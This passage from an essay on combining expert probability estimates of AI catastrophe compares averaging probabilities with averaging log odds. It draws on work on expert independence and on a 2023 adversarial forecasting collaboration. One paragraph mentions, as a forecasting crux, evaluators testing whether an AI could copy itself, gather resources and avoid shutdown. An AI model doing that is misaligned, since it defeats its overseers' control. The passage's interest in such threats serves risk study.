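Suppose a first warning has doubled a reader's odds of catastrophe, raising the probability from 10% to 18%, as in the earlier example. A second, fully independent warning of the same strength would double the odds again, from 2:9 to 4:9, or 31%. If the second expert only repeats what the first says, the reader should stay at 18%. If the second expert checks the argument and would repeat a true warning 90% of the time but a false one 60% of the time, the second warning multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. The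 odds become 3:9, or 25%.

Several outlets reported Soares's 95%, but all were repeating one remark to The Times, so a reader who saw four headlines had seen only one estimate. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote their book together, so their agreement should count for little more than one opinion. It is harder to tell how independent Hubinger and Hinton are. They gave much the same figure in the same month, and if Hinton was partly reacting to a number already in circulation, their estimates count for less than two independent ones.

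A second expert's opinion adds evidence if they reached it separately, for example from their own experiments, or if they heard the first expert's reasons and looked hard for mistakes, because they might then have disagreed. Goldman thinks novices can often expect scientists to criticise each other in this way. But he rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should assume independence whenever they have no evidence against it. People in the same field often take ideas from the same third person, so some dependence is normal even between experts who have never met.

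For this reason, the larger side isn't automatically more credible. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with them, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders. When nearly all experts agree, a novice may be able to rely on the numbers alone, but experts on AI catastrophe are far from that level of agreement.

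### When a follower's choice of leader is informative

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) explains the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Several sensible people believe a forecast only because a particular meteorologist made it. They may know nothing about the weather, but they can be good judges of meteorologists. Their trust is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable, which makes the forecast more credible.

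Coady is right about this when the novice is unsure how good the expert is. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an expert is well informed. A well-informed expert would give a warning with probability 80% if catastrophe is coming and 20% if not, while an uninformed one would give it half the time in either case. Averaged over the two possibilities, the warning is 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.9 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, which raises the reader's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 17%. If the reader then learns that a careful judge of experts relies on this one, and becomes 80% sure that the expert is well informed, the ratio rises to 0.74/0.26 ≈ 2.8. The reader's probability should then be 24%, even though the judge knows nothing about AI.

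Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows how to reconcile this with Goldman by asking whether someone could have predicted the second opinion from the first. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after deciding that she is reliable. If we didn't know what Chad thought of Beth, his copying is useful evidence that he trusts her. If we already knew that he trusted her, we could have predicted his answer from hers, so it adds nothing to the evidence we already had from his trust.

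If a thousand engineers accept Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI because he won a Nobel Prize, their agreement adds very little, since the reader can look up the prize too. Colleagues who worked with him for years and trust his judgment for reasons that outsiders can't see would add more, but their trust would still be evidence about Hinton's reliability rather than new estimates of the risk.

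Barnett's test also detects dependence between people who have never communicated. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that works 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a chicken is male, the chance that they are right is 90%, the same as for one of them. Forecasters who all start from how rarely a species dies out could agree for the same reason, and so could safety researchers who all accept one argument about how AI systems acquire goals. Small differences between estimates don't prove independence either, since someone could change Hinton's 10% to 12% on a whim without adding any information.

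### The effective number of experts

Most experts are neither copies of each other nor fully independent. A simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, each with an error of variance σ² (the square of its typical size), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates then has an error of variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

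The average of m independent experts would have an error of variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent experts. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.

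| Experts asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The correlation in the formula is between the experts' errors, not their answers. Barnett points out that two people who each get five questions in six right must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they work separately, because both are usually right. That kind of agreement is welcome, but agreement is harmful when it comes from shared mistakes, such as when everyone learned the same false assumption from one paper.

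Nobody can measure ρ for AI catastrophe estimates, because that would take many similar questions with known answers. A shared mistake moves all the estimates together without changing their spread, so the spread doesn't reveal ρ either.

How much confidence an average deserves depends heavily on whether the experts' errors are correlated. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten experts' log odds have a mean equivalent to 10% and a standard deviation of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about 0.47 in log odds, or a range of roughly 6% to 15%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error rises to about 1.57 and the range widens to 2% to 35%.

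### Averaging within groups and then across them

The formula suggests grouping experts who share sources and training, averaging the estimates within each group, and then averaging the group results. If errors are almost perfectly correlated within groups and unrelated between them, each group amounts to one independent opinion, whatever its size. With this method, a community can't increase its influence just by having more members who publish estimates.

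Weighting groups equally overcorrects when the correlation within them is only moderate. Suppose ten experts from one community average 5% and a lone outsider says 95%. Weighting all eleven experts equally gives 13%, and weighting the two groups equally gives 50%. If the ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the outsider is as accurate as each of them, the ten should count as 1.8 experts, which gives about 37%. That is uncomfortably high when ten of the eleven experts said around 5%, and it depends on assuming that the outsider is equally accurate and independent.

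The choice of groups can matter even more. All the groupings below use the five-estimate example and plain averages of the probabilities.

| Grouping | Averages within groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| five separate estimates | 95%, 25%, 10%, 3%, 0.4% | 26.7% |
| safety specialists (95%, 25%); AI researchers (10%); tournament forecasts (3%, 0.4%) | 60%, 10%, 1.7% | 23.9% |
| safety specialists (95%, 25%); everyone else (10%, 3%, 0.4%) | 60%, 4.5% | 32.2% |
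| subject specialists (95%, 25%, 10%, 3%); generalist forecasters (0.4%) | 33.3%, 0.4% | 16.8% |
| the near-certain individual (95%); everyone else (25%, 10%, 3%, 0.4%) | 95%, 9.6% | 52.3% |

Depending on how they are grouped, the same five numbers give results from 17% to 52%. The last grouping is the hardest to defend, because Soares and the safety leaders have read much of the same literature and many of them know each other. The tournament grouping is easier to defend, because its two medians come from people who answered the same questions in the same competition. But a reasonable person could choose any of the first four.

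A reader should group the experts by who trained together, who works together and whose arguments they rely on, and do so before looking at the estimates, so that the results don't influence the grouping. Grouping experts by their answers repeats the mistake of choosing an expert by their answer. If several groupings seem reasonable, the range of results is more informative than any one of them.

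### Whether novices can judge experts at all

Levy thinks novices can't apply Goldman's criteria well enough to settle a dispute. For example, to check whether experts are suitably independent, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. This varies between fields, and outsiders don't know it. A biologist who accepts the theory of evolution largely on trust isn't a blind follower. In Levy's view, a novice who judges these matters is doing the same thing as an expert who judges questions outside their own field, and is at least as unreliable.

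Levy accepts that people use the criteria and that doing so can make sense, but he says the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor they employ, and someone who trusts a different institution will trust the people it endorses. A reader who has followed MIRI for years could check credentials, interests and agreement conscientiously and still end up at a 95% chance of catastrophe, because the reader would be relying on people MIRI recommends. Levy advises people to trust well, which he admits may not be very useful. The advice is even less useful for AI than for climate change, his main example, because someone who trusts mainstream scientific institutions will at least find that those institutions agree about climate change.

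Levy argues that novices can't reliably judge which side to take in a dispute. His argument counts most heavily against a reader who gives one expert all the weight, because that reader has made such a judgment. It counts less against equal weights, because the case for them starts from the reader's inability to tell which expert is better.

Suppose you know nothing that distinguishes the people behind the five estimates, but you put 60% of the weight on one estimate and 10% on each of the others. The weighted average is 61% if you favour Soares and 14% if you favour the superforecasters. You had no more reason to make one of the five possible choices than another, and averaging their results gives 26.7%, the same as equal weights. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the numbers averaged. So if you can't tell the experts apart, you should expect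 equal weights to do at least as well as any unequal ones.

That argument requires a list of experts. Weighting everyone with an opinion equally would count people with no relevant expertise as much as Hinton, and excluding them already requires a judgment about who is an expert. Grundmann suggests that novices start with the members of the scientific community, provided that it admits people for talent and training and lets them compete openly, and then look for agreement among them. This gives a reader grounds for including both Hinton and LeCun. It is less clear whether to include Yudkowsky, or superforecasters whose skill has little to do with science.

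Equal weighting is therefore a sensible default for a list of experts that the reader already has some reason to trust. Giving some experts more weight requires evidence that they are more accurate than the others. The reader still has to decide who belongs on the list, and whether to count Soares and the safety leaders as one opinion or two.

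## Averaging the probabilities

Once a reader has decided how much weight each expert deserves, the simplest next step is to average the probabilities. Statisticians call this a linear pool. If expert i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

With a weight of one-fifth each, this is the plain average that gave 26.7% for the five-estimate example.

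*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the method to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. Trusting only Soares is technically a linear pool too, with a weight of 1 on him and 0 on everyone else. Dietrich and List call that case a dictatorship.

Linear pools have two attractive properties. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave for that event, so adding questions about unemployment to a survey cannot change the pooled probability of extinction. And if all the experts give the same probabilities, the pool gives those probabilities too. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with both properties. The method is also hard to get badly wrong. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it frequently beats more sophisticated rules, which often overfit, or fit chance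 patterns in past data.

Even so, Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified only as a fair procedure, not as a way of getting at the truth. An average gives every expert a say, but it may ignore some of the information behind their opinions. A reader who mainly wants an accurate number needs a different reason to average the estimates.

### When one expert is right and nobody knows which

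The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes one situation in which the linear pool is exactly right. One expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that already account for all the available information, and the other experts' numbers add nothing useful. You have no idea which expert is the good one, even after hearing all the answers.

The formula then follows from ordinary probability theory. Let wᵢ be your probability that expert i is the good one, in which case the chance of catastrophe is pᵢ. Exactly one of these possibilities is true, so the overall chance is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ, which is the linear pool. A weight of 20% on Soares therefore means you think there is a one-in-five chance that his estimate is correct. If you lower his weight to 5% and divide the rest equally among the other four experts, the pooled estimate falls to 13.9%.

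You should set the weights after hearing the answers, because an answer can be evidence about the person who gave it. For example, you might trust a stranger's judgment at first, then stop trusting it when he puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%.

All five could also be wrong. You can allow for that by adding a sixth possibility with your own estimate. If you give it a 20% chance and divide the other 80% equally among the five, the pooled estimate is 21.5% if your own estimate is 1%, and 31.3% if it is 50%.

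The assumption also determines what you should average when an estimate has several steps. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they do, while another gives 10% for each. Ignoring other risks, their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The 41% figure is correct if one expert is right about both steps, while 25% is correct if being right about the first step has nothing to do with being right about the second.

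An average can be badly wrong when the experts have different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* acknowledges this, although it defends averaging. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by 3 to 1, so their combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1. The right answer is therefore 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25% in both cases, because an average can't be above the highest estimate or below the lowest.

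Whether to average the AI estimates depends partly on why the experts disagree. If they have seen different evidence, a reader should try to add it up. But if they have seen much the same evidence and interpret it through incompatible worldviews, the reader is closer to the case in which one of them is right.

### Two months of trying to agree

The best test of this took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed strongly about AI risk tried to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and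 generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to put it above 10%.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The participants had eight weeks. The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

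| Group | Stage | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | start | 0.54% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | end | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | start | 28.4% | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | end | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two sides barely moved towards each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI (OpenAI had just released GPT-4). Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate to correct a typing error.

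The size of the gap shows little, since the organisers chose people for being far apart. The gap's persistence is more informative. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

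### What the participants disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

Events in the near future also explained little of the gap. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

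Part of that is arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1% can't expect to change their mind much, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. They can expect at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The two groups disagreed more about what would happen after 2030. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

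The two groups were much closer on a broader set of disasters over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the median estimate of the chance of extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Some of their disagreement is therefore about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. But their medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were still 32% and 1%, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

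Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed on more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

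### Different models or different information

These results somewhat favour the linear pool. The sceptics and the concerned group spent two months sharing their evidence and arguments, and they still disagreed by a factor of more than 100. If one group had merely lacked facts that the other had, two months should have closed more of the gap. They seem to have had different models of how the world works.

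Another possible explanation is that people dislike changing their minds, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory. Some of the stubbornness in the AI project may therefore have little to do with AI. The project's groups were also small, and people chosen for their strong disagreement may be harder to persuade than most experts.

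Even if the disagreement is about models, all of the models may be wrong. The sceptics, for example, could be right that extinction is hard to bring about but wrong that society will respond well. Some disagreements shouldn't be pooled. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind views of AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A reader has to settle the definitions before averaging, and a moral disagreement about how bad extinction would be shouldn't affect the estimate of its probability.

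The sceptics' estimates are also stronger claims than they may look. Someone whose overall estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group's 20% is correct, because 0.6% × 20% accounts for the entire 0.12%. That means being more than 99% sure that the other side's number is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about long-range forecasts that many participants on both sides stressed. The concerned group's 20% is compatible with much more doubt. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the sceptics were right, and otherwise put the risk at 40%, would also arrive at about 20%.

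A sceptic can reply that 99% confidence is reasonable because long arguments about the future have usually turned out to be wrong. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly wrote that if an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it is not good enough. That might justify a low weight on the concerned group, but somebody who can't assess the arguments has little basis for a weight as low as 0.6%. Something like the linear pool fairly describes such a person's ignorance, though the weights are open to argument.

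### Expected value

The linear pool also has an advantage when people need a probability to make a decision. Suppose you can choose between a certain prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. One expert puts the chance of the event at 10% and another at 0.1%, and you think they are equally likely to be right.

If the first expert is right, the gamble is worth 10% × 500 = 50. If the second is right, it is worth 0.5. The average is 25.25, so the gamble is worth taking. The linear pool gives the same result, because the average probability is 5.05%, and 5.05% × 500 = 25.25. Averaging the log odds instead would give about 1%, and the gamble would seem to be worth only about 5.

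The difference grows if the second expert says 0.0000001%. The linear pool is still about 5%, and the gamble is still worth about 25. Averaging the log odds would make the gamble look like a bad deal even if the prize were a thousand times larger. That seems wrong if there is an even chance that the first expert is right, because the second expert's confidence, however extreme, shouldn't cancel that chance.

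The same reasoning applies to AI precautions. If the risk is 26.7%, a measure that halves it is worth up to 13.3% of everything at stake, and that value would barely change if the superforecasters lowered their estimate from 0.4% to zero. But this conclusion depends on how much weight each expert gets. If the second expert in the gamble had inspected the machine and the first had guessed, the second would deserve more weight, and the safe prize would probably be the better choice.

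Averaging the probabilities first can also give the wrong answer when the decision depends on something other than a single probability. Suppose one expert estimates a 10% risk of extinction per decade and another 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. Over the 7.4 decades to 2100, their estimates imply total risks of 54% and 0.7%, which average to 27%. Averaging the two rates first and then extending the result to 2100 gives 32%. The 27% figure is correct, because each decade that humanity survives is evidence for the second expert. It is safer to work out what each expert's view implies for the question at hand before averaging.

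### Informed low estimates

The linear pool is barely affected by how low a low estimate is. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives 5.05%, and averaging 10% with 0.01% gives 5.005%. Yet moving from 0.1% to 0.01% takes evidence that is about ten times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. If the second expert is an insider who knows that the event has been called off, the average loses nearly all of that information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* makes this criticism and says that averaging on a logarithmic scale gives low probabilities more influence.

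But a low probability doesn't always come from special knowledge. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. The first gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Only the second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin. The first expert's one in a million is what anyone would say without inside information.

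Superforecasters' low estimates for AI catastrophe probably resemble the first expert's answer more than the insider's. The sceptics in the 2023 project relied heavily on how slowly the world usually changes, and nobody has inside knowledge that a catastrophe will not happen. The concerned group could still be wrong, since people can easily claim special knowledge they don't have. But the usual complaint that averaging wastes information is weaker here than it would be against an average that ignored a real insider.

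### How one high estimate can dominate

High estimates, on the other hand, have a large effect on the average. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in 100. If that were right, a ticket for a $10 million jackpot would be worth about $100,000, but it is really worth ten cents.

Nobody should average those ten answers, because anyone can look up the odds of a lottery. But the same numbers could be answers to a different question, one where the outlier is right. In a reply to the lottery example, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them notice that the sequence is long and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in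 ten. A reader who sees only the numbers can't tell whether the outlier is badly wrong or is the only person who checked.

In a linear pool of 100 equally weighted experts, one expert can't move the average by more than one percentage point. But one point is a lot when everyone else's estimate is tiny. If 99 experts say 0.4% and one says 95%, the average is 1.35%, more than three times the estimate the other 99 gave. If that one expert said 0% instead, the average would be 0.396%, only slightly below 0.4%.

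The same thing happens in the five-estimate example.

| Estimate | Contribution to the average (percentage points) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.0 | 71% |
| 25% | 5.0 | 19% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 2% |
| 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.3% |

Soares's estimate alone accounts for 19 of the 26.7 points. The average of all five would fall to 17.7% if he lowered his estimate to 50%, but it would still be 26.6% if the superforecasters divided theirs by a thousand. The 2023 project has the same imbalance. A linear pool of all 22 final estimates is about 12.1%, and the concerned group accounts for 11.9 points of it.

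The average therefore depends heavily on how a reader treats the highest figure, including the condition attached to it. Cutting the 95% to 57%, as in the earlier example where the condition had a 60% chance of holding, would lower the average of the five estimates to 19.1%.

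## Averaging the odds

Averaging the odds gives very low estimates much more influence than a linear pool does. In the five-estimate example, it lowers the combined estimate from 26.7% to 13.4%.

### How the geometric pool works

An ordinary average doesn't work for odds because the result depends on whether you state them for or against. The five estimates average about 3.9 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, or 80%, almost entirely because of Soares's 19 to 1. If you average the odds against catastrophe instead, the superforecasters' 249 to 1 has the most influence, and the probability of catastrophe is 1.7%. The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, gives the same probability either way.

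A geometric pool (some writers call it a logarithmic pool) is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The easiest way to calculate it is to average the log odds and convert back:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = Σ wᵢ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

The five estimates have log odds of 2.944, −1.099, −2.197, −3.476 and −5.517, which add up to −9.345. With equal weights, the average is −9.345/5 = −1.869. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.154, which is a probability of 0.154/1.154, or 13.4%.

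The result is lower than the linear pool because an expert's influence now depends on how far their odds are from even. On the log scale, 0.4% is 5.5 units from an even chance and 95% is 2.9, so the superforecasters move the result more than Soares does. If you cut Soares's weight to 5% and divide the rest equally among the others, the geometric pool is 5.9%, compared with 13.9% for the linear pool.

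### Pooling before or after new evidence

The best-known theoretical argument for the geometric pool is that it has a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose new evidence arrives and all the experts agree on how strongly it favours catastrophe. They can pool their old estimates and then update the result, or they can update their own estimates first and then pool them. A rule has this property if both orders give the same number.

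For example, one expert says 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and another says 50% (1 to 1). Their geometric pool has odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Updating the pool gives odds of 3 to 3, or 50%. If the experts update separately, the first moves to 3 to 9 (25%) and the second to 3 to 1 (75%), and their geometric pool is again 50%.

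The linear pool fails this test. The average of the two original estimates is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and updating that gives 9 to 7, or 56%. But the average of the two updated estimates is 50%.

In 1984 Christian Genest proved that, under certain conditions, weighted geometric pools are the only rules with this property. The linear pool is also consistent, though, if its weights change as evidence comes in. The second expert thought catastrophe more likely, so that expert also gave the new evidence a higher probability, in the ratio of 5 to 3. If you believe one of the two is right, you should now give the second expert a weight of 5/8 and the first 3/8. The weighted average of 75% and 25% is then 56%, exactly what you get by averaging first and then updating. External Bayesianity is therefore attractive mainly if you have decided to keep the weights fixed, even though it sounds like something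 any sensible rule should have.

The experts may also have collected evidence separately. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who have watched different tosses of the same coin and pool their probabilities for every possible bias it could have. Suppose they started with the same opinion, then one saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 in 100. The geometric pool matches the opinion of someone who started with that same opinion and saw 50 heads in 100. Someone with all the data would have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but understates the strength of the evidence by half.

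That result requires more than a single probability from each person, though, and most AI experts publish only one. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, use a similar example in which two evaluations of an AI model record 12 failures in 20 tasks and 18 in 20. Starting from no opinion about the failure rate, the first evaluator should put the chance that the next task fails at 13/22, or 59%, and the second at 19/22, or 86%. Geometrically pooling their full probability distributions over the failure rate gives 72.7% for the next task, which is also the plain average of the two probabilities. Averaging the log odds of the two probabilities gives 75.2%. Someone who had seen all 40 results would say 73.8%. So an argument for pooling full distributions geometrically can become an argument for averaging the probabilities when each expert supplies only one number.

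### Accuracy on questions with known answers

In practice, averaging odds has usually scored better than averaging probabilities. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested several methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their own method, which averages the log odds and then makes the result more extreme, beat several common alternatives. Averaging the log odds without that last step also beat the mean and median of the probabilities.

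A test on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave the same order on two scores, both of which are better when lower. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Forecasting 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

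| Method | Brier, all forecasts equal | Log, all forecasts equal | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log, recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The differences between the methods are real but small. When all forecasts were weighted equally, the log scores were 0.438 and 0.409, equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 64.5% and 66.4%, respectively. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching from averaging probabilities to averaging odds. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered trivia questions, and the two kinds of average did about equally well.

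Some of the geometric pool's advantage on Metaculus probably comes from giving more extreme answers than the linear pool, rather than from averaging odds as such. The Metaculus community was underconfident in its early years, so almost any rule that pushed its forecasts towards 0 or 1 would have improved them. In a later test on 899 questions, the recency-weighted geometric pool had a log score of 0.370 and the mean had 0.392. Making each more extreme by roughly the best amount for those questions changed the scores to 0.350 and 0.355, which removed most of the gap.

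The bigger problem is that these questions were unlike the question of AI catastrophe. They had all resolved, most within a few years, and more than a third of Metaculus's resolved yes-or-no questions had come out "yes". The 847-question test also used only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so it couldn't show how the two pools perform when somebody says 0.4%, let alone one in a million, which is where they differ most. The evidence modestly favors the geometric pool for ordinary forecasts, but I wouldn't assume the same for extinction without another reason.

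### Extreme estimates

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but log odds have no limits, so one expert with an extreme enough figure can move a geometric pool as far as they like. The table shows the effect of changing one of the five estimates at a time.

| Change to the example | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| 95% becomes 57% | 19.1% | 8.3% |
| 95% becomes 99.9% | 27.7% | 25.4% |
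| 95% becomes 99.99% | 27.7% | 35.1% |
| 0.4% becomes 0.1% | 26.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.4% becomes one in a million | 26.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.4% becomes 0% | 26.6% | 0% |

If Soares said 99.9% instead of 95%, the linear pool would rise by one percentage point and the geometric pool by twelve. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% replaced Soares's estimate, the geometric pool would be higher than the linear one. Someone who says one in a million instead of 0.4% is claiming evidence about 4,000 times as strong, and the geometric pool applies no discount to that claim. Few people can tell from introspection whether their estimate should be one in ten thousand or one in a million, yet the choice could determine the pooled estimate.

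An estimate of exactly 0% or 100% overrides all the others. Huang's 0% would make the pool 0% even if a thousand experts disagreed with him, and if another expert said 100%, the formula would give no answer. You can avoid this by replacing 0% with a small number, but the result then depends on which number you choose. If Huang's estimate takes the place of the superforecasters', reading his 0% as 0.1% gives 10.5%, while reading it as one in a million gives 2.9%.

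The geometric pool copes better with a lone high estimate that isn't close to certainty. When 99 experts say 0.4% and one says 95%, the linear pool gives 1.35% and the geometric pool gives 0.44%. The geometric pool also handles the lottery example much better, giving a chance of about one in 20 million, which makes the ticket worth around 50 cents instead of $100,000. But it would give the same answer in the virus example, where the outlier was the only person who had checked, so it largely ignores a lone high estimate even when that estimate is well informed.

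### Probabilities that don't add up

*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a different objection. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. For event A the odds are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3, and their geometric mean gives a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry B and C get 32.5% too. The total is about 97% when it should be 100%. The rule also gives "A or B" 67.5%, more than the 65% from adding their separate figures. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one-third, so the total is 100%.

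Defenders of the geometric pool reply that you should pool the three events together, by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In this example, that also gives one-third each.

A drawback of rescaling is that the answer for one outcome depends on how you divide up the others. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert gives the beds 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. In whole numbers the odds are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Their geometric mean is 15:3:2, which gives the first bed 75%. But if you ask the same experts only whether the monster is under the first bed, they answer 60% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 68%.

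This could easily happen in a survey about AI. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction, while another gives 1% and 10%. Their totals for either disaster are 22% and 11%. The geometric pool of those totals is 15.7%, but geometrically pooling all three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment and neither) and then adding the first two gives 9.7%. Linear pooling gives 16.5% either way.

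Splitting an outcome into parts can lower its share of a geometric pool but never raise it. The way a questionnaire divides outcomes can therefore shift the result in a predictable direction, even though the choice of categories is not evidence about AI. Anyone who uses the geometric pool should choose the outcome first, pool the answers to that single yes-or-no question, and not break the result down afterwards.

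### Extremising

The geometric pool always lies between the highest and lowest estimates, so like the linear pool it can be too moderate when experts have different evidence pointing the same way. Extremising is meant to correct this by raising the pooled odds to a power, a, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. If a is above 1, the probability moves further from 50%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues give two explanations for why making averaged forecasts more extreme often improves them, in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One applies mainly to averages of probabilities. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecast can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Averaging log odds may avoid this. For example, if the best estimate is 1% and two forecasters miss it by a factor of ten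 in the odds, one in each direction, their forecasts are 9.2% and 0.1%. The mean of those probabilities is 4.6%, but averaging their log odds gives 1%.

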